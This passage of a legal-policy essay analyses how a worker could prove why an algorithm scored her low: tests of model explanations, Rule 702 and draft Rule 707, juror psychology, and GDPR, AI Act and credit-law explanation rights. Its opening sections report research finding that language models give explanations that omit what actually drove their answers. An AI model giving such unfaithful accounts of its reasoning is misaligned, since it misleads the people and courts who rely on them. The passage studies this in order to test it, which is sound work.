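The expert should remove whatever Nina suspects lowered her score, such as the references to medical leave, and see whether the score rises. He should also correct any fault the model's explanation gives, for example by adding a missing certificate, and see whether that helps. Rastogi made this second kind of change to his quiz profiles by adding the missing fact, and compared its effect with that of an irrelevant sentence of similar length. He needed the comparison because an irrelevant sentence could also change the model's choice,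 particularly when he added it to the profile the model had criticised. In one group of models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did, but a second group showed no clear difference.

An expert could also use the trick with the photographs by telling the model that Nina had scored 76 and asking why. If it explained her strengths just as confidently, the company would have trouble presenting the model's explanation of her actual score of 46 as evidence.

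The expert has to run Nina's own file, because averages from published tests can't show whether the trait changed her result. An effect of 3 percentage points may mean that the trait changes the result for only a few applicants in every hundred. Deleting a word that reveals the trait may also leave other clues to it in the file. Karvonen and Marks found that models still favoured applicants with ties to historically Black colleges after the researchers had anonymised the résumés. A changed result may also be only part of the proof. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) discusses Behm, an applicant with a mental illness whom an employer rejected after a personality test. Even if a better test result would have got him the job, he would still have to show that his illness caused the bad result and was not relevant enough to the work to justify rejecting him.

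Luo and colleagues try to prevent a model's answer from depending on anything its explanation leaves out. Their software deletes everything in the input that the explanation did not cite as an influence, then asks the model again, so the final answer cannot depend on the deleted material. On the hint questions, the correlation between what affected the answers and what the explanations cited rose from about 0.3 to about 0.9. An employer could do this before making a decision, but doing it afterwards would produce a new decision without showing the reason for the old one.

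Studying the model's internals avoids relying on its words at all. As a model reads a résumé, each stage of its calculation produces a long list of numbers, *v*. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists over texts about different groups and used the difference to find a direction, *u*, associated with race or gender. They then moved every résumé to the midpoint, *b*, along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

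This edit to the model's internals cut the differences in interview rates to under 2.5% in every test and usually under 1%, including when only a college hinted at race. It was meant as a remedy, but it could also serve as evidence. If neutralising the direction for race changed one applicant's result, that would suggest race had affected it, even if the model's reasoning never mentioned race. The inference is not conclusive, since the direction may carry other information, and the edit made one model noticeably worse at a general knowledge test. An employer that rents its model also could not run the test without the vendor's help, because it requires access to the model's internals.

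## How judges and jurors respond to algorithmic explanations

Even if Nina's expert finds out exactly why she scored 46, the explanation won't help her if the judge excludes it or the jurors ignore it. In an American discrimination suit, a judge decides what evidence the jury may hear and whether there is enough of it to hold a trial. A jury then usually decides whether the employer discriminated, although judges decide disparate impact claims under Title VII without a jury.

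### The expert and the reliability test

Interpreting a model takes specialist knowledge, so a party that wants to explain a score normally calls an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party must show it is more likely than not that the expert's opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

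In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for checking whether expert scientific testimony is reliable. It suggested that they ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it. The evidence must also "fit" the dispute, because a sound answer to a different question doesn't help the jury. The Court extended this check to testimony from engineers and other technical experts in *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999).

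Instead of calling an expert, a party might have a human resources employee print a chart from a vendor's dashboard and read it to the jury, even if the employee doesn't know how the software produced it. Writing for the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, Judge Jesse Furman (2026) accepts in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 does not clearly cover a witness who merely "pressed the button". Another rule lets a party certify that a printout is authentic, but the printout can still be wrong.

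### What happened to Rule 707

The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would require a party to meet the same four requirements when offering machine-generated evidence that would count as expert opinion if it came from a person. The committee published the draft in August 2025. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026).

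Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad a term. On 7 May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but decided to consult technology experts before publishing it again. The committee above it took no action in June, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

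Rule 707 remains a draft as of December 2026. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from LCJ, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

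The revised draft is still a useful guide to what a careful judge might ask. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under the committee's note, judges would consider what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether the other side and independent evaluators have access. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually conclude that its reliability is unproven. A party could overcome that conclusion by having an expert describe the training and show a low error rate.

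That last allowance suits facial recognition better than employment scores. A tester knows who is in each photograph, but nobody has an independent list of what each worker's performance score should have been.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead fill the gap by extending the rule against hearsay, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). The rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and he would also apply it to the output of an AI system. Furman thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

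Bellin's idea might help workers. Under existing hearsay rules, a party can use its opponent's statements against it, including statements by the opponent's employees about their work. No court has treated a company's scoring system like one of its employees, but if courts did, Nina could use the system's explanation against the company, while the company could not freely use it in its own defence.

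### Two honest charts

Suppose Nina sues over her medical leave, and the company used the balanced formula, under which she would have kept her job if she had only one of the two flags. Each side calls an honest expert with a correctly made SHAP chart. The company's expert compares Nina with the average worker and ranks complaints first, while Nina's expert compares her with a worker who has neither flag and ranks low activity first.

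Both charts would do well on some of the *Daubert* questions. Researchers have published SHAP, tested it and criticised it at length, and users had downloaded its software package 193 million times by February 2024 (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025, *The explanation dialogues*). But if engineers accept SHAP for debugging a model, that does not mean they accept it as proof of why someone lost her job.

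The question about error rates is harder to answer for a complicated model than for a simple formula like this one, whose weights an expert can calculate exactly. With a complicated model, she can measure how far an estimated weight is from the exact one, but respectable explanation methods often disagree, and there is no agreed right answer to check them against. There is also no standard for which comparison group to use in an employment case.

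Fit is the bigger obstacle. If the law requires but-for causation, the jury has to decide whether Nina would have kept her job without the leave. The company's chart could correctly rank complaints first even if the leave was a but-for cause. A careful judge could therefore let the company's expert say that complaints lowered the score, but stop her from saying that the leave made no difference. Nina's expert would face the same limit, since ranking activity first doesn't prove that Nina lost her job because of activity. The score of 54 from a rerun without the activity flag fits much better, provided her timesheets link the flag to the leave.

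If the court required only a motivating factor, even the company's chart would help Nina. The chart gives low activity a weight of −4, which is evidence that the flag played some part in the score, and it wouldn't matter that complaints played a larger part.

If the company withheld its model and Nina's expert had to chart a substitute model, the judge might rule that the expert had too little data. Having a chart excluded would hurt Nina more than the company. She might not have enough evidence left to reach a trial, while the company could still have a manager testify that he dismissed her over the complaints, which is enough under *Burdine*.

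### A chart that the manager read

If the manager saw the chart before dismissing Nina, the company could also offer it to show what the manager believed, without claiming that the weights are accurate. The reliability test would probably not apply, because a manager can sincerely rely on an unreliable chart. The judge could tell jurors to consider the chart only as evidence of what the manager believed.

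This would help the company, because many courts protect an employer who honestly believed a mistaken reason. A chart too unreliable for an expert to defend could therefore still support the manager's account. A chart produced after the dismissal can't support that account, and neither can a language model's assessment produced then, so the chart's date may matter more than its accuracy.

### Eight judges and some hypothetical defendants

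Judges have to understand an explanation before they can decide whether it is reliable or what it proves. Yacoby and colleagues studied eight sitting judges from two American states who had spent an average of 16.4 years on the bench. All already worked with the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial.

The researchers interviewed each judge over video for about an hour and asked them to think aloud. On average, each judge worked through 4.4 invented cases based on real ones from a county in Iowa. In each case, the judge read the defendant's record and the tool's recommendation, chose the conditions for release, and then saw counterfactual explanations. These listed single changes to the record that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient. The judge could then revise the decision.

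At first, the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts. One saw a version with one missed court date instead of two and thought the defendant's record now showed only one. Others asked what a hypothetical pending charge was for, although the tool would have treated any pending charge the same way. Explanations that included changes in both directions were especially confusing, because the changes could not all have happened.

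When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored the changes and kept their original decisions. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" The researchers suspected the instructions were poor, so they gave the last four judges a live presentation with examples of how to use the explanations. Nearly all of those judges could restate the explanations correctly, but they still didn't use them.

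The judges had some reason to react this way, because they had to decide what to do with a particular defendant, and a hypothetical missed court date is not a fact about him. The explanations were evidence about how the tool worked, and several judges said they paid the tool little attention anyway. One said they never looked at its recommendations when deciding cases in court. Another said they would question the tool if one small change moved its recommendation several steps. The researchers had hoped judges would use the explanations this way, but this judge said so only when the interviewer asked about such a case.

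An employment trial is different because the jury may have to decide what would have happened without the disputed factor. Yacoby and colleagues point out that judges learn but-for reasoning in law school, and that many discrimination cases depend on whether a manager would have treated someone of another race or gender the same way. Judges may therefore cope better with "the software would have scored Nina 54 without the leave" than with a page of altered profiles. The study did not test this, and eight judges making bail decisions are weak evidence about employment trials. Still, a lawyer would be wise to present one counterfactual at a time, have it change the disputed factor, and say plainly that it describes the software.

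### What the public thinks of algorithmic decisions

Jurors don't have a judge's training or experience, so surveys of the public are a better guide to their starting attitudes. For the RAND study *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) surveyed a representative sample of 5,000 Americans. Each person read two short scenarios. In one, an organisation rejected a well-qualified job applicant after reviewing a résumé and a video interview. In the other, a state agency wrongly flagged an eligible person's unemployment claim as possible fraud and denied it. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI algorithm or human staff made each decision.

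| Share who agreed that the process | Job: AI | Job: human | Benefits: AI | Benefits: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was unfair | 65.3% | 23.4% | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| may miss the best candidates, or make too many errors | 79.8% | 59.8% | 72.4% | 56.1% |
| was not transparent | 60.0% | 50.9% | 60.2% | 45.8% |
| may be biased against certain groups | 55.3% | 52.5% | 47.1% | 44.1% |

People rated the algorithm as much less fair than the human decision-makers, and the gap was largest for the job applicant, whose scenario included no proof that the decision was wrong. The gap in the benefits figures is slightly too large because some people had already read about one bad AI decision. Among those who had read about a human decision first, 65.4% called the algorithm's process unfair, compared with 40.5% for the officials' process.

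In the job scenario, the organisation described its assessment in the same words whether software or staff carried it out, but people were more likely to call the process opaque when it involved software. This suggests that a general description of an employer's software may not reassure people.

The researchers also asked people to imagine being the applicant or claimant. Participants were slightly more likely to say they would take legal action against an algorithm's decision than against a person's. Saying so in a survey is easier than suing, since real workers have to find a lawyer and may fear for their next job. But the result is evidence against the worry that people won't sue because they can't tell whom to blame.

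### Less outrage about discrimination

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, whose participants included technology workers. People seem to have been less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less likely to find the company legally liable. This was mainly because they attributed less prejudice to the algorithm.

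The two results are compatible because the researchers asked about different things. People in the RAND survey judged whether a process was fair, and nobody told them that it had discriminated. Bigman and colleagues described discrimination and asked people how they felt about it and whom they blamed. Someone can think that software makes careless and unfair decisions but isn't prejudiced against women.

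The RAND figures on bias show a similar pattern. The overall differences between humans and algorithms were only about 3 percentage points, and the difference in the benefits scenario was not statistically significant. Among people who thought the hiring process was unfair, 73% suspected bias when humans had decided, compared with 63.4% when an algorithm had. This comparison is imperfect because relatively few people called the human process unfair, and some may have done so because they suspected bias. But a majority also chose AI when the survey asked in general terms who makes less biased decisions.

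Treyger and colleagues conclude that the lack of human agency is unlikely to protect algorithms from harsh judgments in court. This is plausible in disputes about errors or unfairness, but in disparate treatment cases the worker has to prove a discriminatory motive, which people are reluctant to see in software. More workers might sue over algorithmic decisions and then find it harder to persuade a jury. That gives their lawyers another reason to focus on the people responsible for the score.

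Explaining where an algorithm's bias comes from may not restore people's outrage. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on hiring with 716 people. Telling some participants that algorithms learn from past discriminatory decisions had no effect on their views. Information about the history of discrimination itself made people from historically advantaged groups more critical of discriminatory algorithms but made people from disadvantaged groups more positive about them. Expert testimony about biased training data may therefore change fewer jurors' minds than the worker's lawyer expects.

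### How jurors build a story

These surveys measured reactions to a paragraph or two, whereas jurors hear days of conflicting testimony. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the best-known account of how jurors make sense of it, the story model. In this model, jurors arrange the evidence into a story about what people did and why, filling gaps with what they know about the world. After the judge explains the possible verdicts, they choose the one that best matches their story. They are more confident in a story if it covers most of the evidence, is coherent and has no plausible alternative.

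In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), Pennington and Hastie tested whether stories affect verdicts. They gave mock jurors the same evidence about a killing but varied its order. Some evidence followed the order of events, which made a story easy to build, and some followed the order in which witnesses had testified. When only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, 78% of the mock jurors voted to convict of murder, compared with 31% when only the defence's evidence did.

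No published mock-jury experiment appears to have compared a table of feature weights with a manager's account of the same dismissal. The story model implies that jurors would favour the manager's account, though this is only an inference. He might say that customers kept complaining about Nina, that he warned her twice, and that he finally lost patience. This account has a beginning, a motive and an outcome. A table with −5.4 for complaints and −4 for activity has no sequence of events and no motive. Jurors would probably turn the numbers into details of somebody's story or forget them. They could favour the manager's account even if he were sincerely mistaken about his own reasons.

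By the same reasoning, the table should be most useful for discrediting a story. Suppose the manager testifies that he followed the score and that the complaints caused Nina's dismissal, but the company used the lopsided formula. A rerun would show that she fell below the cut-off even without the complaints, which would undermine his account. Nina could then offer a different story, in which she fell ill, the software penalised the hours she missed, and a manager approved thirty dismissals in one morning. The numbers would support one step of that story, and she would need her timesheets and the manager's emails to support the rest.

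Jurors might instead be too impressed by a neat chart. The note to the revised Rule 707 suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. The RAND survey, which covered decisions by algorithms, gives some reason to think that people are already sceptical. But jurors may react differently when a confident human expert presents the chart.

In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give mock jurors the same dismissal and vary whether the employer's reason came as a table, a manager's testimony or both. They should also vary whether the reason was true. Otherwise, the experiment would measure how persuasive each format was but not whether it helped jurors tell true reasons from false ones, as a court needs it to.

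### What lawyers want from an explanation

State and colleagues sought legal experts' views on charts like these, approaching about thirty specialists in European data protection law and the transparency of automated decisions. Nine completed a usable questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. The experts imagined they were advising a bank whose software had refused someone credit. They saw a SHAP chart of the model as a whole and two explanations of the individual decision, which could be another SHAP chart, a table of counterfactual explanations or a pair of if-then rules.

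The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they left out necessary information. The researchers could not identify any one method as complying with European data protection law. The experts' views on compliance depended largely on whether an explanation would help customers exercise their rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

The experts saw explanations for two customers whom the model had rated as high risk, one correctly and one wrongly. Their answers about the two differed little. A result from nine people can't prove much, but it is discouraging, because someone who contests a decision usually wants to show that it was wrong. The study also assumed that the bank was voluntarily giving truthful explanations, which an employer in a lawsuit would have less reason to do.

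### Should the law ask for a justification instead?

One response to results like these is that law needs justification more than explanation, as Górski argued in 2026. An explanation shows Nina how the result came about, while a justification gives grounds for thinking the result acceptable under some standard, such as a contract, a statute or the company's own policy. Henin and Le Métayer drew a similar distinction in *Beyond Explainability* (2021), where an explanation can refer to the system alone but a justification must refer to a norm outside it.

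There are good reasons to accept the argument. Even with a perfect list of weights, Nina would not know whether seven complaints are enough to dismiss someone, or whether the company should have discounted four from the same angry customer. Judges give reasons that the parties can examine and appeal. State and colleagues also think a person should be able to understand the normative basis of an automated decision as well as its logic. Employers in Germany and France already have to justify many dismissals, and a SHAP chart would do little to help them do so.

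A good justification can hide the real cause. Roger Reeves's employer gave a reason that would have justified firing him, and the jury didn't believe it. Most workers have something on file that could count against them, so an employer with an unlawful reason for getting rid of someone can usually give a respectable one instead. In Nina's case, the company could cite the seven complaints, and a language model that had never seen her score could write a persuasive letter about them.

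Asking only for a justification would also fit American discrimination law poorly. It would make unlawful many dismissals that at-will employment allows, and excuse an employer who discriminated but happened to have good grounds available.

Górski's argument works better in a British unfair dismissal claim, where the employer's reasonableness matters, but only after the employer has shown its actual reason for the dismissal. If Nina's company dismissed her for low activity, it could not win by proving that seven complaints would have been a reasonable ground.

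## The Austrian credit score and the legal right to an explanation

In most of the United States, Nina would have to sue before anyone had to tell her how she got a score of 46. European law lets people ask without suing. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. If software alone made an important decision about them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this included an explanation of one person's result, because only the regulation's non-binding preamble mentions one. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the argument in a case about a phone contract.

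### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to say no more than it already had, and lost in 2019. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

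CK now had a final court order but still no explanation. The company disclosed nothing more, and the city authorities responsible for enforcing the order decided that it had done enough. CK challenged their decision before a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert said it had to disclose the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

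CK had good reason to want the explanation checked, because the information she received, including the score, suggested that her credit was very good, yet the phone company had turned her down on the ground that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Vienna judges worried that if nobody could test an explanation, any company could give a false one. They referred the matter to the CJEU, which interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute.

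### The procedure "actually applied"

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The judges reasoned that the right to contest an automated decision would not fully protect someone who could not understand the reasons for the decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and a company cannot refuse to give one because its system is complicated.

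The words "actually applied" matter most to a worker because they require a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one. Reasons that a language model wrote months after scoring Nina would probably not meet that requirement, although the CJEU did not discuss that situation.

One possible reason for CK's mismatch is that the company withheld the profile it had prepared for the phone company. In that case she could demand a copy, because a profile that a company generates about someone is personal data. If the profile differed from the result she had been given, the company also had to explain the difference. An employee could make the same argument if her employer disclosed a respectable annual rating but used a separate ranking to choose whom to dismiss.

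### Why the formula is not enough

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU wanted CK to understand the decision well enough to challenge it, and few people could do that from a formula. In the Houston teachers' case, by contrast, the judge wanted teachers to be able to find errors, which required the calculation.

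The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to explain a profile like CK's by telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, the common kind of explanation closest to a but-for test. Suppose Nina worked in Vienna and her employer used the balanced formula. A proper answer would tell her that she would have scored 54 and passed if she had logged 400 hours. Together with her timesheets, which show that medical leave caused the shortfall, that answer would give her most of what she needs to prove what caused her score.

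However, the judgment does not specify which data the company should vary, so the employer could still mention only the complaints. Under the either-flag formula, the employer could say that no single change would have helped. Nina should therefore ask about each fact separately and about both together. The CJEU suggested the method as one a national court might accept, so she could not be sure of getting answers in that form.

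The bigger gap is that CK may be unable to check for herself whether the company's explanation is true. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to do so. The CJEU replied that she could check her own personal data under the general right of access, but it did not adopt the expert's list or require the company to give her the means to test its account. As a means of proof, the right is therefore weaker than the remedy the Houston judge had in mind. CK can hold the company to its explanation and compare it with the refusal, but she may need a regulator or a judge to investigate whether it is accurate.

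### Trade secrets go to a judge

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes the explanation contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

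This procedure would have suited the Houston case, where the teachers' rights also conflicted with a vendor's secrets. It would also help a worker whose score depended on her rank among colleagues, because a judge could examine the colleagues' data without releasing it. But even if the worker won the argument about secrecy, she might see only part of the material. If a regulator told her that the calculation was correct, she would have to trust the regulator.

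### When a score is itself the decision

The right to an explanation of the logic normally depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An employer could try to avoid Article 22 by having a manager sign the dismissal. The CJEU dealt with a similar manoeuvre in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency.

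A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it would not disclose the factors or their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The CJEU rejected that division of labour. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also pointed out that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could refuse to explain because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain because it generally did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

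The same gap exists in employment when a vendor scores applicants, an employer rejects the low scorers, and each can refer questions to the other. Under SCHUFA, a vendor whose scores determine the outcome would owe the applicant an explanation directly, even though she has no contract with it. The scoring would also be unlawful unless it was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, with safeguards in each case.

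The result rested on a factual finding about how banks used the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A worker such as Nina would need a similar finding, for example that her manager approved every name on the list. To establish her right to an explanation, she would first need to know what happened to the other people on the list, but her employer holds those records. Dutch judges have already had to decide how much weight to give a human signature in cases brought by Uber and Ola drivers.

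It is also unclear how far SCHUFA applies within a single company. The CJEU stressed the danger of a gap between two firms, whereas Nina's employer both calculated the score and acted on it, so it could explain either step. But much of the judgment relies on the score's influence, and it would be odd if an employer could avoid the ruling by using its own software.

Even if the manager's role means Article 22 does not apply, Nina keeps the ordinary right to her data. She could obtain the 46, the two flags, the 360 hours and the seven complaints, generally within a month and free of charge. With these she could spot a wrong entry, and her lawyer would know which features to ask about, but they would not explain the decision. An employer that argues the manager made the decision would also have trouble defending a later claim by blaming the software.

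### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a second right, which is not limited to fully automated decisions. It applies when the organisation using an AI system, called the deployer, bases a decision on the system's output. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

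For Nina, the first element would mean explaining how the score of 46 reached the manager, whether he had anything else to read, and whether he could have kept her. The second would mean giving the company's reasons for dismissing her, including any unrelated to the software. These requirements fit a mixed decision better than the GDPR does. A feature-weight chart alone would not satisfy either element, because it describes the score but not the manager's role.

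Article 86 covers the systems listed as high-risk in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, sets out the employment uses in the annex, which include filtering applications, evaluating candidates, monitoring performance, and deciding on promotion and dismissal.

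The hardest phrase to interpret is "on the basis of". The preamble refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output, which suggests a fairly high threshold. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that Article 86 must reach further than Article 22 after SCHUFA, since otherwise it would add nothing. They would include any use that is by its nature capable of substantially influencing the outcome. Wendehorst had recommended a right of this kind to the ministry before the Act existed, so she is not a neutral reader, but the argument is sound. If a manager spends an hour on a file that has "46" at the top, the decision would probably be covered on their reading, but perhaps not on the narrower reading that the preamble suggests.

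Article 86 of the AI Act also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a fully automated dismissal falls under the GDPR. EU or national law can make further exceptions. Some listed systems are not high-risk because they do not materially influence decisions, but that exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as most worker-scoring systems do.

The Act's definition of an AI system could exclude Nina's case. An AI system must infer from its input how to produce its output. If someone at the company wrote the rule "deduct 8 points for low activity", software that applies it may not qualify. A formula that a computer fitted to past employees' records is more likely to qualify. So the simplest scoring systems, whose reasons would be the easiest to state, may fall outside the Act's right to an explanation, although the GDPR covers both kinds.

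### Does Article 86 apply yet?

On its face, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the AI Act that July through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus, which moved the high-risk rules for employment to 2 December 2027. The postponed high-risk rules are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment changes neither its wording nor its date, although news of the delay led some people to assume that everything had moved. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also shows the general start date as unchanged.

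It is much less certain whether a worker can already use this right. An employer could argue that no system has high-risk status yet, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. That argument isn't very strong, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and the legislature could easily have postponed Article 86 too.

A better argument comes from the transitional rule in Article 111, which the same amendment rewrote. Under this rule, "this Regulation" applies to high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the Chapter III date only if their design changes significantly from that date onwards. If the date for employment systems is 2 December 2027, every employment system now in use predates it. Read literally, the rule would leave Article 86 formally in force but with no employment systems to apply to until then, and some systems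 would remain exempt for years afterwards.

The purpose of the rule supports the opposite reading. According to the amendment's preamble, the exemption is meant to give providers time and to spare existing products new requirements and certification. Telling Nina what part a score played in her dismissal requires neither. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also describes older systems as exempt from "the high-risk obligations", which is narrower than an exemption from the whole Act. A worker therefore has a respectable case that the right already covers her, but the employer will probably contest it, and she would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

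The postponement clearly delays the duties that would produce evidence. From December 2027, employers will have to tell workers that they are using a high-risk system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Until then, an employer that kept no log could honestly answer an Article 86 request from memory. Even after the duty to keep logs starts, six months is a short time for a worker who first has to find a lawyer.

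### Written reasons for platform workers

The EU gives stronger rights to people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Under the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, though software may support the decision. This rule covers self-employed workers as well as employees.

The platform must also explain any decision that an automated system made or supported, and provide a contact person who can discuss it. If the platform suspends or terminates an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A worker can ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise and reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where it can't, offer compensation.

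The directive covers decisions that software merely supported, so a courier does not have to prove how heavily the manager relied on a score. A GDPR claim may depend on that point. Platforms must separately disclose the main parameters their systems use and the relative importance of each. She could then compare that general description with the reason she was given.

The timing also makes the written reasons useful as evidence, because a company that must give them on the day of the dismissal cannot wait to see what the worker alleges. If the letter mentions cancelled deliveries and a witness later talks about fraud, the courier can point out the contradiction to the court. She can also ask the court to order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material, under suitable protection. But a prompt, specific letter can still be wrong. The person who signs it may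 know only what the screen displayed, and the directive cannot improve that person's understanding of the system.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. A directive does not by itself bind a private company, so a courier in a country that is late cannot sue a private platform under the directive alone. Judges there must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she may be able to claim compensation from the state. Before relying on any of these rights, she needs to know whether her country's law is in force. Nina, who works in an ordinary call centre, would not be covered in any country unless its legislature chose to go further than the directive.

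### American reason codes

American law has required explanations of automated scores for decades, but for loans rather than jobs. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses an application must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It cannot just say that she fell short of the required score. The lender must describe factors it actually scored, and it may not omit a principal reason because its connection to creditworthiness seems strange. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

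Lenders usually produce these reasons from reason codes, short standard phrases that software attaches to the features that lowered an applicant's score the most. Suppose, for example, that the pass mark is 70 and an applicant scores 45.

| Feature | Most points available | Average for people who just passed | This applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| Debts compared with credit limits | 30 | 18 | 10 |
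| Years in current job | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Recent credit applications | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 71 | 45 |

The software subtracts the applicant's points from the comparison figure for each feature and sorts the differences. Compared with people who just passed, she lost 10 points for her time in the job, 8 for debts, 6 for payment history and 2 for recent applications, so the notice would list "length of employment" first. If the software compared her with the maximum score for each feature instead, the losses would be 15, 20, 16 and 4, in the same order, and debts would come first. A notice with room for two reasons would include length of employment only under the first method.

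None of the four factors is a but-for cause. Full marks for debts would have raised her score the most, but only to 65, and she would still have failed. Reason codes identify what lowered a score, and an applicant who paid off all her debts because of this notice would be refused again. A lender also does not have to explain how a factor counted against her. It can list "length of residence" without saying whether she had moved too recently.

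Still, a similar duty would change an employment case considerably. Nina would get a dated list naming "logged hours" without having to sue. If a rerun showed that the company had left out a principal reason, the omission would break the rule whatever the motive. In a discrimination suit, she would still have to persuade jurors that the omission hid an unlawful motive. But Congress has passed no general law requiring private employers to explain a dismissal or rejection this way.

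### Kistler v. Eightfold

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to obtain some of these protections through a law about background checks. In January 2026, they sued Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software, in a California court. They allege that the company gathers information about applicants, some of it from outside their applications, and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for how well each person matches a job. They say they never had a chance to see or correct what it reported about them. Eightfold denies that it scrapes social media and says it works with data that candidates submit or its customers provide.

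The suit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and a similar California statute. The federal law covers reports on a person's character, reputation and personal characteristics as well as credit, if a business supplies them for employment purposes. An employer must get written permission before obtaining such a report. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can then dispute errors with the firm that compiled it, which generally has 30 days to investigate.

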